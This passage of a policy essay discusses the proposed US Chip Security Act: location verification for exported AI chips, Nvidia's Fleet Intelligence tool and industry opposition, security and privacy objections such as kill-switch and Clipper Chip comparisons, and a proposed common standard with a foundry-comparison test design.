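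Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have to study improvements within two years of enactment and could then take up to two more years to require them. It could also waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other export powers couldn't deal with competing foreign chips. Ansari advises governments not to enact requirements as if R&D-stage mechanisms already existed. This version largely follows that advice because it relies on techniques that are feasible when the bill passes. The bill would therefore help enforce export controls but do little for a treaty, which would need meters or licences in chips everywhere, including the United States.

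Whether the Chip Security Act passes depends on the defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to include the act in their version along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips to countries such as China and ban sales of the most advanced ones for 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. These two measures complement the Chip Security Act more than they compete with it, since neither is about adding oversight functions to chips.

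According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In November, the Chip Security Act was still being considered for the Senate bill.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, made a stricter proposal. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, which would be more complex than checking their location. Foster now cosponsors the Chip Security Act.

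### What companies have built and opposed

In May 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them. In December it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location feature as optional software that uses the processors' existing security functions.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to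 MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

Nvidia went further on 1 December 2026, when it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

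If Nvidia can verify chips for many customers in many countries, the industry will have difficulty continuing to call location checks infeasible. But the new requirement is a company policy that applies only to some customers, and it doesn't cover other designers' chips.

Custom accelerators can have similar functions. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. Google's task is easier than a regulator's because it owns the chips and wants the tracking to work.

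### Objections on security, privacy and trust

Any new function can introduce a weakness, and critics have compared the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the American government read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a location check doesn't give anyone a key to a user's data. That is a good answer for location checks, but expiring licences are riskier because someone who stole the licensing key or blocked renewals might be able to interfere with thousands of chips. The June version of the bill avoids this danger by not requiring kill switches. It also says that nothing in it directs officials to require mechanisms that meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

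On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is only partly reassuring, because both versions of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Under that arrangement, neither Nvidia nor the government would operate the whole system. Congress could also limit how long officials keep the record and what else they use it for.

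A chip's location may also reveal little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can't distinguish these cases, so they don't replace rules on remote access. They can still help investigators decide where to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would separate the suspicious ones from those that probably hadn't been smuggled. CSET agrees that the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

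Foreign buyers may worry more about functions the United States could add later than about those the chips have today. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS asks whether the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology.

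Supporters can offer buyers something in return. The Senate bill suggests that secure chips could justify larger and faster shipments, and the June version calls for officials to recommend such changes. But it stops short of banning kill switches, saying only that it doesn't direct officials to require them. Buyers in India or the Gulf would be better protected if outside experts could inspect the firmware and no single government could change what the chip enforced. Making the chips at Samsung instead of TSMC wouldn't remove this concern as long as American companies designed them and signed their firmware.

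### A common standard and how to test it

A common standard should specify what a chip must prove and leave most of the implementation to its designers. Every chip would report its identity and firmware version in the same format, so that one verifier could check accelerators from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The standard would also need approved fuse memories and random number generators for each manufacturing process, and a way to replace cryptographic methods that researchers later break, which is difficult when those methods are built into the hardware.

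Keys need the most care. Each testing site should have its own certificate, so that a regulator could stop trusting keys from one compromised site without rejecting chips from the others. The site should also report how many keys it issued, which inspectors could compare with the number of chips it tested. Someone would have to decide who could sign new firmware or change the rules, and foreign governments would probably want a vote in that decision.

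CSET suggests letting companies try different location methods before BIS decides whether to require particular ones. The same approach would suit a wider standard, since choosing a design too early could lock in one company's mistakes. But the trials should use a common set of tests from the start, or officials would have no fair way to compare the designs.

A useful first test would put the same security circuit on small test chips from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The chips wouldn't have to be full accelerators, so the test could start before any customer had an accelerator made at a second foundry. The organisers would secretly include chips with altered firmware, invalid keys or a changed circuit, and give them all to a verifier who didn't know which foundry had made each chip. The verifier should accept the genuine chips and reject the altered ones at similar rates for every foundry. Independent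 laboratories would also try to break each version, because the weakest one would determine how much a regulator could trust the standard.

The number of chips tested also matters. If the verifier accepted all of 1,000 genuine chips from one foundry, the organisers could be 95% confident that it would wrongly reject no more than about 0.3%. Across 20 million accelerators, that could still mean about 60,000 false alarms. The organisers would therefore need a second trial with real accelerators in working data centres. Tesla's AI5 would be a good candidate if both TSMC and Samsung make it, because inspectors could compare two versions of the same commercial chip.
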